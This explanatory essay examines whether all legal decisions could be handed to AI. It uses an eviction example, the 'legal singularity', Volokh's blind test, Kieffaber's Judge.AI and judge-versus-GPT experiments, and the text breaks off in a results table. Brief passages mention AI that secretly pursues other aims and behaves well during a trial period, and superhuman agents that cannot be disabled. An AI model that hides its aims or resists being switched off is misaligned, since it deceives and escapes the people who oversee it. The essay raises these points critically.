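# Should humans hand all legal decisions to AI? The "legal paradise" question and the loss of human legal agency

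## What it would mean to hand over every legal decision

Full delegation of law to AI is a thought experiment in which AI systems make all legal decisions, public and private, and no human confirms them. Lawyers and computer scientists have argued about computer judges since the 1970s, but full delegation also covers legislatures, police, bailiffs and the legal acts of ordinary people, such as signing a lease, suing a builder or leaving a house to a niece.

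Suppose AI systems did all of this so well that people no longer needed to perform any legal acts themselves. That imagined state can be called a "legal paradise", though this is not an established term of legal theory. The closest idea to it is a joke in which the American legal philosopher Felix Cohen described a heaven of legal concepts. *Where Is Felix Cohen When We Need Him* recounts that its equipment included a machine for splitting a hair into 999,999 equal parts. Cohen's heaven was open to qualified jurists, but a legal paradise would have no work for them.

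### An eviction without people

Suppose a tenant falls two months behind on her rent and her landlord wants to evict her. She says the boiler broke in November and the landlord took seven weeks to fix it. The local statute lets a tenant withhold rent when a landlord fails to make repairs "within a reasonable time".

Under full delegation, the tenant does very little. The landlord's AI agent (a program that pursues a goal on someone's behalf without step-by-step instructions) sends her a notice. Her own agent offers to pay the arrears over six months and, when the offer is refused, files a defence about the boiler. An AI judge reviews the payment records and maintenance log, finds that the heating was off for seven weeks, decides whether that was reasonable, and either orders her to leave or lets her stay. She learns the outcome from a message on her phone. If she loses, an enforcement system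 picks the date and cancels her door code. Some months later, an AI legislature uses several thousand similar disputes to replace "a reasonable time" with a table of fixed periods, say ten days for heating in winter.

### What counts as a legal decision

Full delegation covers legal decisions in the broad sense, meaning any choice that makes, interprets, applies, enforces or uses law. The legislature's new table of repair periods is an example of making law, as are regulations, by-laws and, in common-law countries, the precedents that courts set. Adjudication means deciding a dispute by finding the facts and applying the law to them. The AI judge does both when it decides how long the heating was off and then whether that was too long.

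Enforcing the law involves choosing whom to pursue, as well as more or less mechanical steps such as cancelling a door code. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects that AI agents may in time decide for themselves which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. Police officers and benefits officials make these choices every day, and never opening a file is also a choice.

The private use of law is easy to overlook, but it must account for most legal decisions. People contract, sue, settle, plead guilty or not guilty, and make wills. Many of these acts exercise a legal power, an ability the law gives people to change rights and duties by their own act. When a tenant signs a lease, she creates a duty to pay rent without needing an official's approval. Buying a loaf of bread is also a contract, so handing over every legal decision would include handing over everyday purchases.

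This raises the question of where wanting something ends and deciding it begins. Under full delegation, the tenant can still tell her agent that she wants to stay near her daughter's school, and a good agent would take that into account. But she can't approve or veto the settlement, because that would be a form of human confirmation. In practice, the distinction will be hard to draw. If an agent draws up a woman's will based on what it knows about whom she cares for, she has in some sense still chosen her heirs, but she no longer performs the legal act herself.

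A person who hands over every legal decision gives up a large part of her legal agency, meaning her capacity to understand the law, follow it, use it, contest it and help change it. Legal agency is wider than legal power. A tenant who reads the repair statute, thinks it unfair and campaigns against it is exercising legal agency even if her campaign alters nobody's rights. Under full delegation she would stop using the law, and her objections would no longer reach a human who could act on them. She could still understand and follow the law only if it stayed readable. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI systems come to create and interpret law, it may grow so complex that people struggle to deal with it directly.

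### How much "all" covers

Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes three legal roles for AI agents: subjects of law, consumers of law, and producers and enforcers of law. His main example is a start-up whose founder uses several agents instead of hiring staff. One scrapes websites for market research, which may breach a website's terms of service. Another searches patent databases for ideas for a prototype, which may infringe someone's patent. A third writes growth forecasts for investors, and a glowing forecast may amount to fraudulent misrepresentation. Kolt calls the agents de facto subjects of law because their actions either comply with the law or break it, even though they are not legal persons.

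The same agents soon become consumers of law, because they need it to buy data, license a patent, and perhaps sue a supplier that takes their money and delivers nothing. Today a program has no standing to bring a claim. Kolt mentions that AI agents might get around this by hiring people to act for them, which some platforms already allow. AI systems also produce law when they draft statutes, interpret contracts, and write opinions like those of judges, and they could enforce it by looking for tax evasion or issuing traffic fines.

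*Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system which drafts a contract or analyses a case file is already a "de facto actor" in legal decisions. This is a fair description of the system's influence, but it stretches the word "decision" because the person asked to sign the contract can still refuse.

The eviction includes all of Kolt's roles. The tenant's agent is a subject of law in his sense, because it could lie about the boiler, and a consumer of law when it files her defence. The judge, the enforcement system and the legislature produce and enforce law. Under full delegation, people no longer use, produce or enforce law, but they remain subject to it. The tenant still owes the rent, and she has to move out if the judgment goes against her.

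### Degrees of delegation

Many arrangements are possible between a lawyer with a search engine and a legal system with no human decision-makers. The table lists the main ones for the court and for the tenant's side of the case.

| Degree | In court | On the tenant's side | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | AI reports how similar cases ended; a human judge decides | AI explains her rights; she acts | Everything |
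| Drafting | AI writes a judgment for a human judge to adopt, change or discard | AI writes the defence; she signs it or does not | Everything, but starting from a machine's text |
| Decision with human review | AI decides; the order takes effect once a human judge approves it | AI agrees terms; they bind her once she accepts | Whether each decision stands |
| Decision with appeal to a human | AI decides; the order stands unless someone appeals to a human judge | AI settles; she can cancel within a set period | Only the cases in which someone objects |
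| Full delegation | AI decides; any appeal goes to another AI system | AI signs, sues and settles without her approval | No individual case |

Replacing human review with a right of appeal matters a great deal because it reverses what happens when nobody acts. Under review, a tenant can't be evicted until a human judge approves the order, but under appeal she is evicted unless she challenges it, and people who are ill, frightened or bad at opening messages often don't respond.

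A judge who reviews the system's decisions but has four minutes for each file may approve whatever it recommends, which is close to full delegation. *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity* (Deakin and Markou, 2020) quotes the philosopher John Danaher, who thinks it is hard to find a way for humans to "stay on the loop" and take a meaningful part in decisions without losing the benefits of the automated system. The formal degree of delegation therefore sets an upper limit on human control, but how much control people have in practice depends on their time, knowledge and willingness to disagree with the machine.

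A society could give AI more control over some legal decisions than others. For example, it could let AI decide parking fines entirely but only advise on murder trials. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, consider dividing work between human and AI adjudicators and warn that this brings its own difficulties.

Full delegation can be revocable or irrevocable. A power of attorney lets one person act legally for another, who can normally take the authority back, and revocable full delegation would extend this arrangement to a whole society. Strictly speaking, though, revocable full delegation is close to a contradiction, because taking lawmaking back from AI systems is itself a legal decision, perhaps the largest one there is. People who keep the right to do so have not handed over every legal decision, even if they never use that right.

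People may also keep the legal right to end the delegation but lose the ability to do so. After forty years without human judges, there might be nobody left who knew how to run a court. Kolt also worries that it may become impossible in practice to disable agents whose capabilities exceed those of humans. Evaluating a claim that a delegation is revocable therefore means asking both whether the law allows people to end it and whether they could actually do so.

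### From expert systems to the legal singularity

The hope for a law that answers every question is older than computers. In his 1906 polemic *The Battle for Legal Science*, the German jurist Hermann Kantorowicz mocked the ideal lawyer of his day, a civil servant who sits in a cell with the state code and a "thinking machine", presumably his own head. With these, the lawyer can deduce the correct decision in any case.

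Researchers have tried to apply AI to legal reasoning since at least the early 1970s. D'Amato (1977), in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, asked whether anyone could program a computer to take over the judicial function, mainly to test theories of law. In the 1980s scholars began to build legal expert systems, which, as Alschner (2023) explains in *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?*, turn a specialist's knowledge into a logical decision tree. A system might ask whether the rent is more than eight weeks late and, if so, whether the landlord has served notice. It gives definite answers, but people have to write its rules by hand, and a phrase like "a reasonable time" is hard to reduce to yes-or-no questions. Machine-learning systems instead extract statistical patterns from large numbers of legal texts. They cope better with imprecise language, but their answers are probabilities.

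The phrase "legal singularity" comes from Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto who had co-founded Blue J, a company that uses AI to answer tax questions. Alarie (2016), in *The Path of the Law*, used tax law to describe three gradual transitions. First, the law would rely less on standards and more on rules. A standard is a general test, such as "a reasonable time", that a court applies after the event. People can know a rule, such as "ten days", beforehand, and software could let them query very complex systems of rules. Second, tax law would become increasingly complete and massively complex, but its benefits and burdens would be better aimed. Third, tax law and every other area of law would become completely specified and stay more or less in equilibrium from then on. This last stage is the legal singularity, in which technology has made law complete enough that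 almost no legal uncertainty remains.

Alarie and his colleague Abdi Aidid expanded the idea in their book *The Legal Singularity* (2023). They call the end state "functional completeness", in which practically any legal question would have an immediate and just answer. They expect this to make law fairer and easier to know. Alarie also wrote *Superjustice* (2026) with Samuel Becher. On his website, he describes it as an account of what replaces institutions built around scarcity, delay and inconsistency once law becomes computable. *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?* (Weber, 2020) was among the early criticisms of the idea.

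### A complete law can still have human judges

The legal singularity differs from full delegation because it concerns how completely the law settles cases in advance, not who decides them. A statute could fix the repair period for every fault, season and type of building, and a human judge could still read the answer off the page, roughly as Kantorowicz's civil servant does. A legislature could also leave "a reasonable time" vague and have an AI judge apply it, in which case the AI would have to weigh the cold, the shortage of spare parts and the age of the tenant's child. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Deakin and Markou discuss, would accept an AI judge if it reliably wrote opinions that people regard as sound, a test that doesn't require the law to be complete.

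The inventors of the legal singularity say they want to keep human lawyers and judges. In the University of Toronto's *The Legal Singularity*, a news feature that appeared before the book, Alarie says the technology is not meant to replace legal professionals and would help judges "better exercise their discretion". He adds that the singularity is best seen as a continuing process of improvement. According to Canadian Lawyer, the book argues that lawyers will become more important.

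These assurances are hard to reconcile with the 2016 definition, because a completely specified law leaves hardly any room for discretion. Deakin and Markou accordingly read the legal singularity as an implicit proposal to stop settling disputes by legal reasoning, with "AI judges" as its consequence. Alschner, who is much more sympathetic to the idea, reports that Aidid and Alarie themselves speculate about replacing today's judiciary with a network of systems, some fully automated and some drawing on human intelligence. He adds that the singularity might remove clients as well as lawyers, and gives the example of a factory that adjusts its emissions to constantly changing rules enforced by government software, with no person involved on either side. The fairest reading is probably that a complete law makes human decision-makers easier to remove but does not by itself remove them.

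*Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026) argues that a computational legal order moves discretion into the choice of training data, the features a system measures, the thresholds it applies and the way it handles exceptions. In the eviction case, someone or something has decided whether the data include the age of the tenant's child, and how cold a flat must be before the heating counts as broken. If human engineers or officials made those choices, humans still helped decide the case, though out of sight and well before it reached court. Delegation is full only if AI systems make those choices too.

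Alschner separately doubts that machine learning could ever produce a complete law. A program that classifies workers correctly in four cases out of five makes an informed guess, as a good lawyer already does, whereas the legal singularity is supposed to provide certainty. An AI judge avoids part of this difficulty because it makes the decision rather than predicting it. But the tenant still needs to predict it, and if the AI judge applies a vague standard, she may be no surer in December of where she stands than she would be with a human judge.

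### Can it, will it, should it?

D'Amato's title separates two questions, whether computers can replace judges and whether they should. Discussions often mix in a third, whether they will. Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When "Your Honor" Is a Robot?*, writes that the age of artificial judges is "fast approaching". Kolt cites a 1994 prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless there were credible means of making them safe, and observes that this has not happened. Kulveit and colleagues expect strong incentives to push states towards AI. Delegation could well happen one court and one phone app at a time, without anyone having concluded that it was right. That outcome would be good evidence about incentives, but it would not show whether the tenant ought to have had a human judge.

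The idea of a legal paradise assumes that AI can make every legal decision flawlessly, which leaves only the question of whether humans should let it. *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (2020) points out that if the legal singularity depended on AI with human-level intelligence, it would share all the uncertainty about whether such AI will ever exist. A thought experiment can set that uncertainty aside by assuming the ability. Evidence about existing systems still matters for deciding what to do now, but neither a current system's mistakes nor its good test scores can settle a claim about a flawless one.

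The assumption that "AI decides well" is more useful if it means only that the systems find facts accurately, treat like cases alike, work quickly and cheaply, and reach outcomes that a careful observer would call good. This leaves open whether anything else matters. If the assumption meant that AI is better in every way that could matter, including its right to decide, full delegation would be justified by definition. The same question applies to people, and *Ought Computers Adjudicate?* has a section on whether judges ought to adjudicate.

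One question left open is legitimacy, the right of a person or institution to make binding decisions. This differs from perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that the person or institution has that right. The tenant might trust an AI court that had no right to evict her, or resent one that did. Accountability is someone's duty to explain a decision and, if it was wrong, to bear the consequences or correct it. Even a very accurate court will sometimes misread a maintenance log, and the tenant will want to know who has to answer for the mistake.

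Good outcomes also do not guarantee the rule of law, the ideal that those who hold power exercise it through public, general, stable and intelligible rules that bind officials too. If an AI legislature recalculated the repair periods every night, the tenant would not know from one day to the next how long her landlord had to fix the boiler, even if the AI got the period right every time.

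## The argument that AI should decide because it would decide better

The case for full delegation begins with an ordinary thought, that a job should go to whoever does it best. If an AI judge would get the tenant's case right more often than a human judge, and would take an hour and cost almost nothing, it is hard to see what she gains by waiting months for a human. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

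1. Legal questions have better and worse answers (the answers premise).
2. AI would reach the better answers more reliably than people do, and faster and more cheaply (the performance premise).
3. What matters in a legal decision is the quality of the result (the results premise).
4. The gains are largest, and safe, if people hand over everything (the completeness premise).

The answers premise requires only that some decisions be worse than others, not that every case have a single right answer. Evicting a family because a judge misread the maintenance log is surely worse than letting them stay, but whether the premise holds for harder questions depends on what legal judgement is. The performance premise is a forecast in arguments about real courts, but it is true by assumption in the legal paradise. The results premise rules out the idea that it matters who decides. Without the completeness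 premise, the other three would support using AI only where it does better.

None of the main writers who favour AI in law defends all four premises. Most defend one or two and would give people some role in the system.

### What human justice costs now

The performance premise compares AI with the lawyers and courts that people have now, and many people have no lawyer. *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of debt collection in the United States, where lawsuits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. More than 70% of defendants lose by default because they never respond, even though many of the claims have no merit. New York offers a tick-box form for responding, but defendants filling it in must decide whether to invoke "laches", a doctrine about claimants who wait too long to sue. When the non-profit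 Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form, it had to go to court over the state's ban on practising law without a licence. It won protection at first but lost it on appeal.

An AI agent that ticked the right boxes would only need to do better than no response at all, which does not take a brilliant lawyer.

Lawyers are expensive even at small firms, whose clients paid $260 an hour on average in a 2017 survey that Curl and colleagues cite. But the lawyers collected payment for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day and spent much of the rest finding clients and chasing bills, so they effectively earned $25 to $40 an hour. At large firms, the median partner charged $1,050 an hour in 2024. Another 2017 survey found that a patent dispute worth less than $1 million typically cost the two sides $1 million to fight, more than the amount at stake.

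Delay and inconsistency are especially visible in the US immigration courts. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, a data centre at Syracuse University, counted more than three million pending cases there in December 2023. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. These courts are an extreme case, but the greater consistency of other courts does not help an applicant assigned to the first judge.

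A single AI judge would presumably give the same Colombian applicant the same decision in every courtroom. That would make the system more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since a judge who refused everyone would also be perfectly consistent. The Miami figures show that at least one of the two judges was getting many cases wrong, but not which one.

The figures suggest that the current system performs poorly, which makes it easier for AI to do better, but they don't show that AI would. The problems could also be fixed in other ways. Curl and colleagues think high legal prices come from choices about procedure, pricing and how the profession governs itself, and that none of the causes is intrinsic to legal work. A legislature could, for example, simplify New York's form this year without appointing AI judges.

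### Volokh's blind test

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) gives the fullest defence of the premise that AI should be judged by its results. Volokh argues that if a program diagnoses illness reliably, hospitals should use it whether or not anyone would call it intelligent. Likewise, he argues, courts should use a program that writes sound opinions, even if it does not reason as a human judge does.

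Volokh proposes to test whether the opinions are sound through a competition named after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. The program and, say, ten average human performers each complete ten tasks, and a panel of ten experts marks the work without knowing who produced it. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. For the eviction, it would have to match the average housing judge, but a program meant for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges.

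Volokh asks the panel only whether an opinion persuaded them that its result was right, because experts disagree about which outcomes are fair or correct, and a single expert may think several answers defensible. This test lets him avoid much of the dispute about the answers premise. It also lets him build an AI judge out of an AI lawyer. A program that can write persuasive briefs could write the best possible opinions for the landlord and for the tenant, estimate which would persuade more readers, and issue that one.

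Volokh would introduce AI judges gradually. A court would first use the program as a staff attorney, whose drafts a human judge checks. If judges almost never changed the drafts, the court would promote the program to judge, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner and stops checking each brief. He thinks the promotion would have its own benefits, because a human judge with the last word can still favour attractive litigants or lawyers who donated to the judge's election campaign. Businesses could try the idea first by agreeing to AI arbitration (private judging under a contract).

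Persuasion is a poor test of factual questions, such as whether the tenant's heating was off for seven weeks, and Volokh would score the contestants' answers to those on accuracy. He would show them recorded testimony and documents from cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later. He concedes that such cases are not entirely representative, because in many real disputes nobody ever learns what happened.

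Volokh's trust in persuasion is harder to accept. He replies that the panel would consist of retired judges with decades of practice at resisting clever advocates, and that we can ask little more of an opinion than that they accept its reasoning. This is a good answer if the program argues about as well as human lawyers, but a much weaker one in the legal paradise, where the system is far more skilled than any advocate the panel has faced. Such a system might make a wrong result look right, and the panel's approval would then partly reflect the system's skill rather than the merits of the case. Volokh accepts something close to this for legal rules whose value depends on their future effects. He says a win in those cases might only reflect the evaluators' own bad predictions, though he still thinks the test is the best measure available.

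A competition with ten tasks would also miss a fault that appears once in ten thousand cases. An odd blind spot in a program affects every courtroom that uses it, rather than just one judge's courtroom. Volokh would reduce this risk by having several independently designed programs vote on disputed facts.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, rejects the whole approach. He argues that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would do so through correlations between features such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Volokh would ask why this matters if the opinions are good. Because they disagree about whether an AI judge should be evaluated by its results, a blind test could not settle their dispute.

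Volokh does not accept that AI should make every legal decision. He suggests that a human council could review the most contested constitutional questions, which would leave an AI chief justice with about 90% of the job. He also sets aside giving political offices to AI. People would choose the AI judges, perhaps running the competition again every three years as the software improved, so the scheme depends on people who know enough law to evaluate them. Volokh acknowledges that if programs replace junior lawyers, there may be no human lawyers left a few decades later to check the programs' work. He expects that some scholars and activists would still understand the legal system well enough. That is possible, but they would have learned it without ever practising.

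### Kieffaber's challenge to textualists

A legal system can also be judged by how well people can predict its decisions. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a democratic republic founded in 2030, where human legislators write the laws and a state-run language model called Judge.AI applies them to every case. Citizens can also ask the model whether something they plan to do is legal. The answer is binding, because the model will rule the same way if the matter later comes to court. The country has no case law, judges, or lawyers. Kieffaber tells readers to assume that the system works, and asks whether the country is a utopia or a dystopia.

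Binding answers would remove much of the uncertainty that a vague statute creates. The landlord could ask in November how long he has to fix the boiler, and the tenant could ask in December whether she may withhold her rent. But each answer would be binding only for the facts they typed in. If the tenant writes that the heating is off and the landlord later proves that one radiator was working, her answer would not cover the case the court decides.

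Kieffaber aims his hypothetical at textualists, who think judges should apply the ordinary meaning of the words a legislature enacted rather than the purposes behind them. He tries to show that their various defences of this view all ultimately appeal to predictability. People want the law to be legitimate so that others will obey it, he says, and they want obedience because lawlessness is unpredictable. He argues that democracy cannot aim at moral goodness, because a large enough majority can enact anything. He also rules out freedom as its aim, which he thinks leaves only predictability. Since human judges are the main source of unpredictability, he concludes, a consistent textualist must welcome Judge.AI.

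The step about democracy needs more argument, because people may value governing themselves even when they govern badly. Democracy would then have a purpose other than good or predictable results. Many textualists could also say that they value other things besides predictability. Kieffaber answers that they are then textualists only "until" something else matters more to them. This seems right, but it is less damaging than he suggests, because most people hold their theories of interpretation until something else matters more.

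Kieffaber is equally unsparing with objections about mercy. Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, steals bread for a starving family and goes to prison. Kieffaber writes that under Judge.AI, Valjean would probably be too frightened to steal and so would stay free. The family would still be hungry. Kieffaber classes such objections as claims of moral injustice and replies that they are not the textualist's concern, since nobody has ever produced a complete account of right and wrong. He accepts that Judge.AI would therefore keep applying the law even if a legislature duly enacted a Holocaust. Justice Antonin Scalia, the best-known textualist, said that as a judge in Nazi Germany he would have been obliged to resign.

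For anyone who isn't already a strict textualist, this example counts heavily against the system. The argument relies on the performance premise and on a version of the results premise in which "quality" means only predictability. Few people judge a monstrous result by its predictability alone. Kieffaber also doesn't hand every legal decision to AI, since his legislators are human and he leaves the executive roughly as it is.

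He ends by predicting that cost will force every competitive country to adopt something like Judge.AI. He says companies will not keep paying $700 an hour for a first-year lawyer when machines already do better work for a fraction of the price. Whether machines already do better work is an empirical question. Even if his prediction is right, a country that adopted Judge.AI to keep up with its rivals would not have shown that doing so was a good idea.

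### Complete law and personal law

Aidid and Alarie expect AI to improve the law itself as well as judging. They propose a legal singularity in response to a system that most people cannot afford or understand. Alschner reports that they expect ordinary people to know in advance what the law requires of them, a condition they call "universal legal literacy". They also expect judges to decide more cases, more accurately and consistently, and legislators to draft better statutes. Laws could also adapt to circumstances, so that a speed limit might change with the traffic or even with the driver's experience.

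Similarly, a landlord's deadline for repairing a boiler could depend on the temperature outside and on whether a child lives in the flat. Such a rule would fit the case better than a fixed ten-day limit and would be clearer than "a reasonable time", provided the landlord could easily look up that week's deadline. Alschner observes that many of the book's examples, such as traffic, involve predictions from plentiful data about the physical world, while the data that matter in legal disputes are often missing or impossible to observe. For example, a system can look up the temperature on any night in November but may have no record of whether the tenant refused to let the plumber in.

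Aidid and Alarie rely on the answers premise more heavily than Volokh does, because an immediate and just answer to every question is possible only if every question has a just answer. They also concede that when racial bias in police arrests feeds into a system that predicts crime, the problem lies in society, and people have to fix it there and not by adjusting the data. This limits the performance premise, because a judge, human or AI, who applies the law faultlessly to the records of a biased police force will still convict the wrong mix of people.

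Becher and Alarie's *LexOptima* (2025) describes a legal system in which communities supply data and algorithms that generate law in real time to suit the context, and legal services are tailored to each person. Becher and Alarie expect this system to improve access to justice, reduce bias, make institutions more efficient and give communities more influence over law and policy. They also call for "robust human oversight" and a human-centred approach, so their proposal stops well short of full delegation.

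Their book *Superjustice* seems to keep the same balance. The summary in TaxProf Blog's *Becher & Alarie* promises justice as a service for everyone and not "a luxury for the few", under hybrid and decentralised forms of government. It also says that human wisdom and AI together can deliver outcomes that neither could alone. If that is true, the completeness premise is false, because a society that removed the humans would get worse decisions. A supporter of full delegation would have to reply that people will eventually add nothing to the partnership. That could happen, but Becher and Alarie's proposals don't depend on it.

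Alarie also has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded Blue J, whose advertisements run above and below the blog's announcement of his book. This doesn't make his arguments wrong, and building legal software has probably taught him a good deal about what it can do. But his commercial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence before accepting his forecasts, especially those about how well software can predict legal outcomes. The opponents of AI have interests too. Volokh expects lawyers to resist programs that threaten their jobs, and they have considerable power to do so through the state bars.

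### Handing over more than the law

Some supporters of delegation see law as one part of a much larger transfer of decisions to AI. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. The essay treats giving them "control over the legal system" as a necessary step in any complete handoff. It is a pseudonymous, personal guest post from a visit to Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and doesn't state Forethought's position.

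Supporters argue that AI could surpass humans in virtue, competence and speed. Evolution limited how fair or compassionate humans can be, but developers could in principle build AI systems without those limits. These systems could also become far more intelligent than people, and could keep up when technological change requires crucial decisions too quickly for human institutions. Bentham's Bulldog adds that almost every past society committed grave moral wrongs, such as torture or systematic discrimination, and that it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. A system that carefully analyzed moral arguments might identify wrongs that human judges and legislators accept without question.

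This last argument is a useful reply to Kieffaber. Judge.AI would faithfully apply an atrocious statute, but the AI systems that Bentham's Bulldog has in mind could recognise it as atrocious. They would also make the law less predictable, because AI systems whose moral views change with reflection could one day decide that the landlord's right to evict was itself unjust.

The essay makes the handoff conditional on strong evidence that the systems are not secretly pursuing other aims. The systems should also have stable preferences, be good at moral philosophy, be willing to revise their values, and be intelligent enough for the decisions in question. They should prove themselves on low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and people should then spend a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with them. These conditions are meant to justify the word "safe" in the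 completeness premise, where Kieffaber simply assumes that the machine works. They would be difficult to check, though, and a system that was hiding its aims would have a strong reason to behave well during the trial period.

To the charge that a handoff would disenfranchise humans, Bentham's Bulldog gives several answers:

- Voters already hand most decisions to representatives, and few people object to denying children the vote. It is plausible that democratic participation matters only because it leads to good decisions.
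- Most minds in the future may be digital. If they can suffer, keeping all power in human hands would disenfranchise far more beings than a handoff would, and one way to hand off is to give those minds political rights.
- People could keep control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe.
- The good at stake is so large that it would outweigh the loss even if participation did matter for its own sake.

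The comparisons with representatives and children leave out that voters can dismiss their representatives and that children grow up and get the vote. Under full delegation, the tenant would be like a child who never comes of age. Neither comparison helps much in deciding whether law can legitimately bind people who had no part in making it.

The argument about digital minds depends on their being conscious, which nobody knows how to establish. It also gives little support to the AI housing court. If the judge is a tool without interests, it gains nothing by deciding the tenant's case. Even if it has interests that give it a claim to vote, that claim doesn't extend to serving as a judge.

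Under the offer to let people keep the solar system, humans could go on hearing evictions, divorces and murder trials for as long as they liked, because every existing court is there. The essay therefore gives much less reason to hand over the boiler case than to hand over decisions about the distant future of civilisation, which Bentham's Bulldog strongly supports.

### More legal work without cheaper justice

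Volokh and Kieffaber both expect AI to make justice cheaper. Curl and colleagues doubt that this will happen by default, because cheaper legal work does not necessarily make it cheaper for clients to get what they want, which is to win a case or settle it well. If each side can produce ten times as many motions and briefs, both may have to do so just to keep the same chance of success.

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. When documents became digital, better search tools could have made discovery cheap. Instead, the amount of material grew, and lawyers could raise their opponents' costs by asking for too much or by burying the useful pages under useless ones. One trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties handed over more than a thousand pages for every page used at trial. The evidence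 on costs is thin and comes partly from groups that want to limit lawsuits. It suggests that a large gain in productivity failed to make litigation cheap, but it can't show that digitisation made matters worse. Contracts for company mergers also grew, from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016.

Curl and colleagues identify two bottlenecks besides this arms race: regulation, such as the licensing rules that Upsolve ran into, and the time people need to decide cases and understand what they sign. They cite a rough forecast by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI could increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Judges would then have to take longer, pass work to assistants or make it harder to sue.

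A supporter of full delegation can argue that much of this helps their case. A society that had chosen to let AI do all legal work would have repealed the licensing rules. Curl and colleagues concede that the human bottleneck would disappear if people gave up oversight, and acknowledge that their wish to keep people involved is a value judgement, not an empirical finding. AI judges might even ease the arms race. Volokh points out that a judge able to read the statute, the contract and the witness statements may not need briefs, and that it would be absurd to run one program just to feed arguments to another.

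This reply may offer the best support for the completeness premise. AI lawyers combined with human judges could be worse than the present system, because the courts would receive several times as many cases with no more capacity to hear them. Hiring enough judges would be difficult. Arbel calculates that if the United States moved all its civil legal aid funding, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts, their capacity would grow by at most 30%, when it would probably need to double.

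But AI judges would end only the part of the arms race that involves legal argument. Volokh treats finding and questioning witnesses as a separate problem, and a landlord with a better agent might still uncover more useful evidence than his tenant. Agents negotiating contracts could also keep trying to outwit each other with longer and longer terms that no person would read. If an AI judge gathered the evidence itself, as judges in some European systems do, richer parties would lose some of their advantage in finding evidence, but they would keep whatever their agents had gained in negotiating the lease.

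AI could also relieve the courts without deciding every case. Curl and colleagues suggest offering AI arbitration alongside ordinary courts, so that someone facing an automated debt claim could choose a quick decision by machine, while a person with more to lose could insist on a human judge. This would capture much of the savings and let researchers compare the two on speed, cost and satisfaction. But it only works if both parties choose freely, and companies often impose arbitration on customers and employees through take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

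## How well AI decides legal questions, and where it is already used

Experiments can begin to test the performance premise for real courts. Researchers have mostly given a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, the same material that human judges used to decide cases under controlled conditions. The best recent models follow written law more strictly than the judges did, but they appear much less reliable when asked what an ordinary word in a contract or statute means.

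### A war crimes appeal

In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School repeated a study in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The case had four versions, with a defendant who was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and a lower court that had either followed precedent or departed from it. According to *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech magazine Computertrends, OpenAI's GPT-4o received the facts, the legal arguments, the relevant statute and summaries of earlier decisions. It then had to affirm or reverse the lower court's decision.

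Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The human judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same study decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran reworded the instructions in various ways to make the model decide more like a judge, but had little success.

The 31 judges were split across four versions, so the human results for each version come from only about eight people. Repeated runs of GPT-4o aren't equivalent to the judges' decisions, because they show how consistent one model is, whereas the judges are 31 different decision-makers. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that the defendant's attributes influenced the judges "at the margins", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

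### A car crash in Kansas or Nebraska

Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary problem and a newer model, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Two American scholars, Klerman and Spamann, had asked 61 federal judges which state's law should govern a lawsuit over a car accident. The most detailed account of the new study outside the paper itself is a French article, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, which explains that the experiment varied three things:

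- **The court's own law.** Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, which looks for the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived.
- **The place of the accident**, which was either Kansas or Nebraska.
- **Sympathy**, which lay with either the injured person or the defendant.

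The case had eight versions. The judges followed the law, as the researchers defined it, in 52% of their decisions, and GPT-5 did so in all of its own. Computertrends gives the scores of the other models Posner and Saran tested.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 92% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 79% |
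| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 50% |

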